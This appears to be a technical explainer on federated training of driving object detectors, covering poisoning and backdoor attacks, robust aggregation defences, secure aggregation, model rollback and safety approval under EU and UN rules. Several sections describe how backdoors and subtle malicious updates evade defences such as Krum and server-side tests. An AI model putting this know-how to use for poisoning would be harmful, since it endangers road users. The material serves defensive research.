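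Some faults raise a client's training loss. In a study of dental X-rays, *Impact of Labeling Inaccuracy and Image Noise on Tooth Segmentation* (2025), clients with wrong labels or noisy images had higher losses and learned more slowly than the others. Excluding the faulty client helped slightly, but even with that client included, the federated model beat models trained on one client's data. A faulty car that labels its own images may not show a high loss, because the loss can fall as the model learns to repeat its own labeling mistakes.

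An attacker can manipulate the training data (data poisoning) or the weights (model poisoning). Some attacks make the detector worse on ordinary images, so normal tests can reveal them. Others plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger the attacker chose, such as a sticker on a stop sign. Without the trigger, the detector works normally and passes the same tests. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* describes how a trigger can make a real object vanish or a "ghost" object appear.

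### An attack on one class of objects

An attack can also damage a single class without any trigger. Chow, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *STDLens*, trained a Faster R-CNN on PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with 20 object classes. The federation had 100 clients, with ten in each round, and 20 of the 100 had manipulated labels for people. The table gives AP in percent:

| Manipulated labels | AP for people | AP for cars |
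|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 74.1 |
| Wrong class | 38.2 | 71.8 |
| Wrong box | 18.1 | 72.8 |
| Person marked as absent | 37.6 | 71.6 |

AP for people still fell to 35.8 with wrong boxes from only five clients. Even the largest drop alone would lower the mAP over all 20 classes by only 1.7 points.

No comparable test on a federated driving detector seems to have followed in 2025 or 2026, and the newer vehicle studies use other tasks. Liu and Papadimitratos (2026), in *FedTrident*, studied cameras that classify the road surface, where an attacker might relabel uneven roads as smooth. *Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured collisions instead of accuracy. Under one attack, driving programs protected by FLAME, an existing defence, had a no-collision rate of 10%, compared with 100% for those protected by the paper's own defence.

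### Five defences against one outlier

Suppose five cars with equal influence return the changes 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.17 and 1.00 for one weight. The first four average 0.13.

| Method | Treatment of the five changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Keeps all of them | 0.304 |
| Norm limit of 0.20 | Shortens 1.00 to 0.20, then averages | 0.144 |
| Coordinate-wise median | Takes the middle value | 0.130 |
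| Trimmed mean | Drops the highest and lowest, then averages | 0.140 |
| Similarity check (Krum) | Picks the change closest to its neighbours | 0.120 |
| Test on server-held images | Rejects 1.00 if it makes the detector worse | 0.130 |

The median and trimmed mean treat every weight separately. A norm limit scales down the whole update, like the clipping used for differential privacy. Krum compares whole updates. With $n$ clients and $f$ assumed attackers, it adds up each update's squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the lowest total. In the example, Krum uses two neighbours, and the totals for the updates 0.12 and 1.00 are 0.0005 and 1.45.

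All five defences handle this crude outlier, but an attacker who sends 0.17 instead of 1.00 would pass the first four. These small changes could still do harm if the attacker repeats them over many weights and rounds. The test on server-held images would catch them only if they made the detector noticeably worse on those images.

The defences also need enough clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) examined federations of four to six hospitals, which are close in size to a federation of data centres. Krum needs at least $2f + 3$ clients to tolerate $f$ attackers, so it can't protect four clients from even one. With two attackers among four clients, none of the robust rules in the study is valid. NVIDIA's cross-border platform has only two clients, so there is no majority to compare an update against.

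Weighting clients by their amount of data creates another weakness. If one client holds more than half of the data, that client's values always determine the weighted median. One centre held that much in Malkani's test on skin images. When it attacked, the attack itself lowered accuracy by 16 to 25 percentage points under rules that used the weights. Under rules that ignored the amounts of data, the attack lowered accuracy by only 2 to 4 points, but the absence of the centre's honest data lowered it by another 7.5 to 10.4.

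### The 2024 test on driving data

*Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Garg, Jönsson and colleagues, 2024) tested eight defences on images from the Zenseact Open Dataset. The task was regression, in which a network outputs numbers instead of classes, and not object detection. The network predicted the car's path as 17 points in space. Four of the 40 simulated clients were malicious. The server picked ten clients at random in each of 30 rounds, so the malicious share of a round varied from 0% to 40%.

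Five of the defences compare updates: Krum; Multi-Krum, which averages several of Krum's best candidates; the trimmed mean; PCA Defense, which compares updates in fewer dimensions; and FLTrust, which compares them with an update the server trained itself. The other three use the server's own images. Loss Defense tests each client's model before averaging, LFR tests how removing each client changes the average, and LossFusion runs both and keeps the better result.

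The most damaging general attack used malicious updates that were close to honest ones. Without an attack, the prediction loss was about 3.0 to 3.6 with every defence. Under this attack, it rose to 4.7 with Multi-Krum, 5.4 with Krum, 42 with LFR, 484 with FLTrust and over three million with the trimmed mean. Loss Defense kept it at 3.0 and LossFusion at 3.1. Loss Defense failed against another attack, which shuffled parts of the model, but LossFusion kept the loss between 3.0 and 3.1 against every general attack tested.

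Random selection helps the attacker. With four malicious clients among 40, about 4% of rounds contain three or more, so a run of 30 rounds has slightly more than one such round on average. The trimmed mean in this study removed two clients at each end, which isn't enough in those rounds. *Adversarially Guided Stateful Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Deep Learning* (Ali, Nepal and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that backdoors grew stronger in rounds where malicious clients happened to outnumber honest ones.

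Garg and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made the predicted path turn when a coloured square appeared in the image. They tried six of the defences against it and measured how much the loss rose when the square was present:

| Defence | Loss without the trigger | Loss with the trigger | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.19 | 3.52 | 0.33 |
| FLTrust | 3.01 | 3.40 | 0.39 |
| LFR | 2.92 | 3.31 | 0.39 |
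| PCA Defense | 3.27 | 3.48 | 0.21 |
| LossFusion | 3.08 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
| Loss Defense | 2.99 | 3.18 | 0.19 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.24 | 3.30 | 0.06 |

The researchers conclude that none of the defences effectively countered the backdoor, although elsewhere in the paper they call Loss Defense and LossFusion effective. Multi-Krum had the smallest increase, but the researchers saw that its predicted paths still followed the trigger. In a test with a photographed road, a person held up the square on a computer screen, and a model trained with LossFusion predicted a path in the wrong direction.

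The table has no result for an unpoisoned model on images with the square. Part of each increase may therefore come from the square hiding some of the scene, so it's hard to say how much Loss Defense achieved. The general explanation for the failures is still convincing. The server's images don't contain the trigger, so the server can't use them to detect the backdoor, and the malicious clients also trained on unaltered images, which kept their updates similar to honest ones.

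The study divided its images among the clients at random. This should have helped the defences that compare updates, because it made honest clients' updates much more alike than they would be in a real fleet.

### When an honest car looks like an attacker

If the change of 1.00 in the earlier example came from the only car that drives in snow, the plain average of 0.304 would be the right result. The norm limit would keep only a fifth of that car's change, and Krum would discard all of it. The test on server-held images might accept the update, but only if those images include snow.

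Experiments show the same problem. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites Touat and Bouchenak's finding that robust methods can filter out honest clients with rare data. Malkani found that the clients with the most unusual updates lost influence. These were the smallest hospital in one dataset but larger hospitals in the other two.

In *DoBlock*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on digits in four visual styles, with attackers among the clients. On one style, synthetic digits, the Multi-Krum defence lowered accuracy from 45% with FedAvg to 30%, and the attackers' backdoor still worked on more than 99% of the images.

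Wrongly excluding clients can harm object detectors too. Chow and colleagues compared their defence with two older ones, both of which eventually found all 20 malicious clients. In the worst case, only 26% of the clients expelled by one of the older defences were malicious, which means it also expelled about 57 of the 80 honest clients. Expelling a fleet's few mountain drivers would harm the detector in the same way as losing them to poor connections.

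The STDLens paper proposes a defence that also looks at each client's history. It groups the updates by the weights in the detector's output layer, then checks how much each client's updates vary over time. In the paper's tests, malicious clients' updates varied less than those of honest clients. The server puts suspicious clients on a watchlist and expels them only if they are flagged repeatedly. STDLens removed every malicious client within 30 rounds without expelling an honest one, and average precision (AP) for people returned to about 52.

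These results may not carry over to a fleet. Chow and colleagues gave every client a random share of the photographs, but a real car that drives the same route every day might also send similar updates. A fleet would also take longer to collect each car's history. Each of their clients took part about three times in 30 rounds. If 100 of 10,000 cars took part in each round, it would take about 300 rounds for each car to take part that often.

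An attacker can also behave well until the server trusts it. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes clients that alternate between honest and harmful updates to rebuild their reputation. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Fire Detection with a Rotating Coordinator* (Argyrou, Bahroun and colleagues, 2026) found with indoor cameras that a client's history can still reveal attacks that a check of a single round misses.

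Comparing cars from similar regions and having engineers review a suspicious group before expelling it can reduce wrongful exclusions. But regional groups are smaller, so an attacker can dominate them more easily, and the server again needs data on roughly where the cars drive.

### Checking updates that the server can't see

Most of these defences need the individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the example with five cars, the server could recover only the sum, 1.52, so it couldn't find the median or determine whether one car had sent 1.00 or all five had sent about 0.30.

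One compromise is to let the server see the sum of updates from each small group of cars. Suppose nine cars form a grid of three rows and three columns, and the server sees only the sum for each row and each column. If one car sends a harmful update, the sums for one row and one column should fail a test on the server's images, and the car where they cross is the suspect. The server never sees an individual car's update, but each update is now hidden among three instead of nine. Several attackers would make the result ambiguous, and a backdoor could pass every test.

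*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) recovers after an attack and gives clients reputation scores, so it doesn't need to inspect individual updates. In a test with 11 honest clients and one that sent random noise, the attacker's score stayed around 0.05 and the honest clients' scores were at least 0.85. Random noise is a crude attack, though, and a backdoor may do no visible damage to recover from.

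Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a car prove something about its update, such as that it respects the norm limit, without revealing the update. *Secure UAV-assisted Federated Learning* (2025) used such proofs in training on small pictures of digits and clothes, a much lighter task than training a detector. Proving that an update respects the norm limit also does not show whether the labels were correct.

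The server could instead ask cars to report their training loss or accuracy. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) detected a client whose reported losses suddenly became erratic. This may work well for faults, but an attacker can report plausible numbers. In *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026), two of ten drones sent poisoned updates and exaggerated their accuracy. Giving more weight to clients with high reported accuracy increased the backdoor's measured effect from 0.24 under FedAvg to 0.30.

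### Identifying senders and removing their contributions

All defences that rely on an honest majority fail if one attacker can pretend to be many cars. Someone who adds 101 fake cars to a round with 100 real ones controls the median. *DAG-CTFL* therefore argues for linking these defences to authenticating the sending device.

A manufacturer could give each car a secret key, stored in protected hardware, and a matching certificate. The car would sign each update, and the server would accept only one per car in each round. The signature identifies the car that sent the update, but the update may still be harmful if the car has a bad camera or its owner has altered its software. Signing can also be combined with secure aggregation, since the server can verify who sent a masked update without seeing its contents.

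To trace a problem later, the server needs a record of which cars contributed to each version of the model. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) includes such records in its design. It also notes that filtering can't guarantee protection if an attacker controls too much of the fleet, and recommends monitoring fleet-wide detection accuracy for changes.

Expelling a car prevents new damage but leaves its past updates in the model. Subtracting those updates doesn't fully remove their influence, because the other cars trained on a model that already contained them. The server would also have to store every update in case it later needed to subtract it. For the standard YOLOv7, with 100 cars in each of 500 rounds, the stored updates would take up 3.7 terabytes and may count as personal data. With secure aggregation, the server can't access individual updates, so it can't subtract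 them.

FedTrident lowers a car's rating when its update looks poisoned, expels the car if the rating falls too far, and then uses machine unlearning to remove the car's earlier contributions. Liu and Papadimitratos report accuracy close to that of training without an attack, but only for classifying road surfaces.

The simplest exact method is to return to a version of the model from before the car first took part and repeat the later rounds without that car. Saving the shared model after each of 500 rounds takes only 37 gigabytes and works with secure aggregation, but repeating the rounds takes time and adds network traffic. Chow and colleagues instead let training continue after expelling the attackers. In one test, the attack began after round 100, the last attacker was gone by round 130, and the detector recovered. That approach works if the server can measure the damage, as it could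 with the AP for people. If nobody knows a backdoor's trigger, the server can't check whether the model has recovered, so going back to an earlier version is safer.

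## Testing and approving a federated detector for the road

After the last training round, the company knows the detector's mAP on a set of test images. Before the detector helps drive a car, the company also has to show that the detector's mistakes will rarely hurt anyone. Federated training makes this harder because engineers can't access much of the training data and every round produces a different model.

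### How one missed frame can cause a collision

The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles include a simple braking model. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian that moves into its path if the time to collision is above

$$\frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

Here $v$ is the closing speed, $\beta$ is a deceleration of 6 m/s², $\rho$ is the 0.1 seconds before braking begins, and $\tau$ is the 0.3 seconds until the brakes reach full force. At 50 km/h, the limit is 1.41 seconds, or 19.5 metres. The rule applies if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, which is about 11 frames at 15 frames per second.

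Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 23 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. The tracking program records each object's movement over time as a track, which it starts only after the detector has found the object in three successive frames. The planning program, which chooses the car's path and speed, receives only tracked objects. If the detector finds the pedestrian in the first three frames, the car has 21.1 metres left when the track starts, and it stops 1.6 metres short of the pedestrian.

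If the detector misses the pedestrian in the third frame, the count restarts and the track begins only with the sixth frame. The car then has 18.4 metres left, 1.2 metres less than it needs to stop, and hits the pedestrian at about 14 km/h. In a test set with 10,000 labelled pedestrians, that one miss would lower recall by 0.01 percentage points.

A tracking program that accepts any three detections within five frames would start the track at the fourth frame, and the car would stop in time. It would also accept more false detections, so the car would brake more often when nothing was there. The same detector, with the same mAP, can therefore be safe enough in one car but not in another.

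### Measures closer to harm

| Measure | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Recall by class and distance | Pedestrians missed when the car is already close |
| Longest run of missed frames per object | Objects that stay invisible to the planning program |
| Time from first visible frame to confirmed track | Late braking |
| False detections per hour in the car's path | Needless braking |
| Collisions and impact speeds in closed-loop tests | The combined effect of all the software |

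By the formula above, a car needs 19.5 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 82.5 metres from 108 km/h, plus the distance it travels before it starts tracking the object. A detector that misses a pedestrian at 150 metres therefore usually has time to find them later, but mAP doesn't take distance into account.

Runs of missed frames matter because two detectors can have the same recall but very different risks. Suppose a video shows 100 pedestrians for 20 frames each. One detector misses each pedestrian in two scattered frames, and another misses ten pedestrians completely. Both find 1,800 of the 2,000 boxes, but the car never reacts to the ten people the second one misses. Long runs are common because successive frames look alike, so a pedestrian in dark clothes who is hard to see in one frame is usually hard to see in the next.

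Testers can compute the first four measures by running the detector on recorded video. Such a test is open-loop, meaning the recording stays the same whatever the detector finds. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a real or simulated car, so braking late changes what the camera sees next.

### FedE2E, a closed-loop test of driving

*FedE2E* (Lian and López, November 2026) compared federated and centralized training in closed-loop tests of end-to-end driving, in which a single network turns camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command into steering and acceleration. The network doesn't output bounding boxes, so the results don't show how well a federated object detector would work.

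The training data came from four towns in the driving simulator CARLA. Three clients each trained on one town and sent their model to the server once. The server had the fourth town's data, including the recorded driving actions, and combined the models in three steps:

1. It ran its own images through each client's model and replaced the stored batch normalization averages with averages from these images.
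2. It aligned each client's internal features $X_k$ with the features $X_s$ of a new model. To do this it found the matrix $R_k$ that minimises $\lVert X_k R_k - X_s \rVert^2$ while keeping the distances between features unchanged ($R_k^T R_k = I$).
3. It averaged the aligned features, giving more weight to clients that agreed with the others, and trained the new model to reproduce both this average and the recorded driving actions.

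The third step splits half of the weight equally among the three clients, so each always counts for at least a sixth. This partly protects a client whose roads differ from the others'. The second step contributed most; without it, the driving score fell from 55.85 to 50.80.

The test consisted of 220 routes. The driving score combines the share of the route the car completes with penalties for infractions, and higher is better. Each of the four towns was a client for all methods except FedE2E and FedDF. FedDF distils the clients' averaged predictions.

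| Method | Driving score, 1 round | Successful routes, 1 round | Driving score, 5 rounds | Successful routes, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 7.05 | 0% | 58.54 | 25.0% |
| FedProx | 26.32 | 1.8% | 26.86 | 2.6% |
| FedDF | 51.78 | 20.6% | 58.77 | 26.7% |
| FedE2E | 55.85 | 24.7% | 60.35 | 27.0% |

The centralized model scored 63.30 and succeeded on 29.2% of the routes. After the first round, FedE2E used plain FedAvg, so its advantage comes mainly from a better start. By the fifth round, it was only 1.8 points ahead of plain FedAvg, whose score had a standard deviation of 1.4 over three runs.

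The driving score can hide changes in safety. FedE2E's score rose between the first and fifth rounds because the car completed 80% of the average route instead of 72%. Its infraction factor, which is 1 for a car with no penalties, fell slightly, from 0.78 to 0.75. Longer drives give a car more chances to commit infractions. After one round, FedAvg had the best infraction factor, 0.93, because its car completed only 8% of the average route. Collisions per kilometre would be a fairer measure, but the published tables don't include them.

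Lian and López also scored driving abilities separately after one round. In emergency braking, FedE2E scored 28.3%, FedAvg 0% and the centralized model 33.3%. Even the centralized model failed most of these tests. The comparison can help researchers choose between training methods, but all the networks are far from ready for real traffic.

### Simulator tests of detectors

CARLA can also supply labelled data for testing federated detectors. Wang and colleagues, who proposed training in stages with roadside servers, built the open-source platform CarlaFLCAV for this purpose. They pretrained a lidar detector on 5,000 simulated scans from one town. Four cars in a second town and three in a third then trained it further, each on 500 scans. On 2,432 test scans from the second town, the best version reached an mAP of 84.58.

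Every federated version scored higher than the centralized one, which Wang and colleagues attribute to what the federated versions had learned about the second town. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of local data than for federated training. A more useful result for safety is that a roadside sensor that helps to label objects improved the detector more when it was placed where the cars' view was blocked than where traffic was heaviest.

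To check how realistic the simulator was, Wang and colleagues trained the same type of detector on 3,000 simulated scans and tested it on real ones from KITTI. Its mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 58%. This isn't directly comparable with 84.58, because the training and test data were both different, but Wang and colleagues call real-world testing indispensable. The detector did not control a car in any of these tests.

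*A Federated Perception Architecture for Robust Safety-Relevant Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an announcement by the research group HABES, describes a newer study in which ten simulated cars in CARLA trained YOLOv8 detectors on different local data. One detector finds common road objects and a second specialises in poles. HABES, which presented the work in April, used a method based on FedProx and reports more stable training and more consistent detection across the cars. The announcement gives no figures, so it isn't possible to tell how large the improvement was or whether it would reduce collisions.

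### Evidence from public roads

The main accuracy studies of federated driving detectors, including FedPylot, FedCKA and *Enabling Federated Object Detection for Connected Autonomous Vehicles*, used recorded data, and none tested a detector in a car on a public road. NVIDIA's released models come closest to production use, but the company's description of them doesn't show how they perform in traffic.

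Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether an approved car contains a federated detector. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer explains its design methods to the approval authority and keeps its confidential safety analysis available for inspection, but the public might never see either one.

More evidence could come from a Swedish transport project that runs until June 2027. The project, described in AI Sweden's *Continuous active federated learning data streams*, aims to keep improving models from continuous streams of data. Its partners expect the results to inform discussions about regulation.

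### Safety standards and regulations

The international standard ISO 26262 covers harm caused by faults, such as a memory error that changes the detector's weights. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs even when everything works as designed, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in the rain. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance on AI in road vehicles, including the data used to train it. All three standards are voluntary in themselves, but manufacturers use compliance with them as evidence that they have worked carefully.

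UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and UN Regulation 156 on software updates are binding in countries that apply them. The EU rules on automated driving require compliance with both.

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its newest rules, which are specifically about automated driving, on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). There are two parallel texts because countries belong to different agreements. Global Technical Regulation 26 takes effect through national law. A country can decline to adopt it if it gives reasons, according to *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified them of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more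 than a fifth object within six months. It is therefore not yet in force in early December 2026.

Both texts apply to cars that drive themselves at least some of the time without the driver watching the road. These cars must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The manufacturer has to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. Authorities can demand further tests, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes. Meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe the rules as relying more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. This leaves room for federated training, but the manufacturer has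 to work out a convincing argument for it. Official guidance on what evidence to provide may not be adopted until March 2027.

The EU already approves fully automated vehicles for fixed areas, fixed routes and automated parking. A European Commission amendment, Regulation 2026/481, changed these rules in March 2026. It lifted the limit on the number of cars approved for automated parking, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The original 2022 text contains several requirements that bear directly on detectors:

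- The car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, at car speeds up to 60 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.
- The manufacturer must address missed and false detections as safety hazards, even when no component has failed.
- Simulation can support the evidence but can't replace the required physical tests.
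- As an indication of acceptable risk, the regulation suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one in ten million hours.

China has also published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which applies to new types of automated vehicles from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

These rules and standards were not written around federated learning. The table therefore lists practical consequences, not quoted requirements.

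| Rule or standard | Training images nobody can inspect | Frequent model changes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Check the training and conversion software on every client | Analyse what each change could break |
| ISO 21448 | Test the conditions that the hidden images should cover | Repeat the tests, because new weights can bring new mistakes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Record how each client collects, labels and checks its data | Link each model version to these records |
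| UN Regulation 155 | Treat every client as a possible source of poisoned updates | Protect each release against tampering |
| UN Regulation 156 | Record which training run produced each version | Identify each version and check whether it affects the approval |
| New UN rules on automated driving | Support the safety case with tests and audits | Update the safety case and monitor the cars |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Explain the design methods to the authority | Change the software identification if the function changes |

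### Training images that nobody can inspect

When a centrally trained detector misses wheelchair users, engineers can look through the training images for missing examples and wrong labels. In a federation, a program on each client can count the labelled objects by class, distance and lighting, but it can't tell whether the labels are right. If the clients are data centres, each company's staff or an independent inspector could check a sample of images on site, but nobody could do this regularly in thousands of private cars.

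The European Commission's regulation names wheelchair users and emergency vehicles among the objects that an automated car may have to detect. Cherukuri and colleagues left these and other classes out of their nuScenes tests because there were too few examples. If a company can't find out how many such examples its clients have, it needs enough of them in its own test set.

After production of the vehicle type ends, the regulation also requires the approval authority to keep the formal approval documents available for at least ten years and the manufacturer to keep its confidential safety analyses for ten years. A client car will probably have deleted its training images by then, but the company can still keep the shared models, the clients' data summaries and all the central test images. If another company is a client, the contract should specify how long that company keeps its records and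 who may inspect them.

### How often the model can change

A document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs states that AI in regulated safety systems doesn't learn continuously on the road. Retraining creates a new version, which needs new validation and a controlled update under UN Regulation 156. The EU rules mention continuous learning only to require that the manufacturer document the data processing.

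The federation can train every night, as long as cars don't start using the new weights the next morning. According to Wang and colleagues, both the provider and the customers must agree to a new release.

A company can't validate every release simply by driving. To support a death rate below the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour with 95% confidence, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a thousand cars 3.4 years of driving day and night. If the company released a new detector every month, no version would come close to that total. The company needs faster evidence from test images, simulators and test tracks, along with a good argument that results from the old version still apply to the new one.

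### A release procedure

1. **Freeze the model.** Choose one round's model, convert it to the form that the car's computer will run, and give it a version number. All later tests use this exact file. Keep a record of the clients and settings that produced it.
2. **Test it on curated central data.** Run the old and new detectors on the same labelled images, which no client has used for training. Include rare objects and difficult conditions, and report the measures above separately for each. Then test the complete driving software in a simulator and on a track.
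3. **Test it on the clients' private data.** Each client runs both detectors on labelled images that it kept out of training and returns only the numbers of found, missed and false objects.
4. **Run it silently.** The new detector processes live camera frames beside the old one, but its results don't reach the planning program. The car records where the two disagree.
5. **Release it in stages.** Once any necessary approval is in place, start with perhaps 1% of the cars, then 10%, then the rest. Include different regions and computer types from the start, and decide beforehand which results will stop the release.
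6. **Keep a way back.** Store the old detector in the car and test the switch back to it. The car should switch only while parked, and the old version has to be compatible with the rest of the current software.

Adding up the clients' counts from the private tests gives a better estimate of recall for all the labelled pedestrians than averaging the clients' percentages. If one client finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians and another finds 5 of 10, their average recall is 70%, but together they found 905 of 1,010, or about 90%. The second client's result still deserves attention, because that client could be the only one with night images. Small counts can also reveal something about a client's data, and a malicious client can report false counts, so the private results should supplement the central tests.

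Silent running has different limits. The car's computer must have enough capacity to run both detectors, and when they disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is right. Lidar or later frames can settle some cases, but others need a person to look at the images, which may not be allowed to leave the car. Because the old detector still controls the car, the test is open-loop and can't show how the new one would have changed the drive.

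Being able to undo an update matters most when the same mistake affects every car at once. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed that the UN rules include an emergency recovery plan for such fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### How many labelled objects a test needs

Suppose the old detector finds 90% of pedestrians and the company wants to notice if the new one finds only 89%. With a separate sample for each detector, the number of labelled pedestrians per sample is

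$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.09 + 0.0979)}{0.01^2} \approx 14{,}700$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two recalls. The value 1.96 gives at most a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size.

Testing both detectors on the same pedestrians takes far fewer labels, because the pedestrians on which the detectors agree don't add noise to the comparison. If the old detector alone finds 3% of them and the new one alone finds another 2%, recall still falls by one point, but about 3,900 pedestrians are enough to detect the drop.

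Video has the opposite effect, because ten frames of one pedestrian contain less information than ten different pedestrians. If results for frames of the same person have a correlation of 0.5, each sample in the first calculation needs 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as many boxes, or about 81,000 boxes from 8,100 people.

The company needs such a sample for every group, such as pedestrians at night, in which it wants to detect a one-point fall. This may be impossible for rare classes. The KITTI clients in Cherukuri and colleagues' study had a total of 170 labelled sitting people. With two separate samples of that size, the smallest fall the company could reliably detect would be about 11 points, from 90% to 79%.

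The company should decide in advance how large a drop in performance it would accept, and release the new detector only if the test results rule out a larger one, because failing to find a significant difference doesn't prove that the new detector is as good as the old one. It should also compare each release with a fixed earlier version, because small drops add up. Ten releases that each reduce recall by 0.2 points would take it from 90% to 88%, but a test with 14,700 pedestrians per detector would have less than a 10% chance of detecting each drop.
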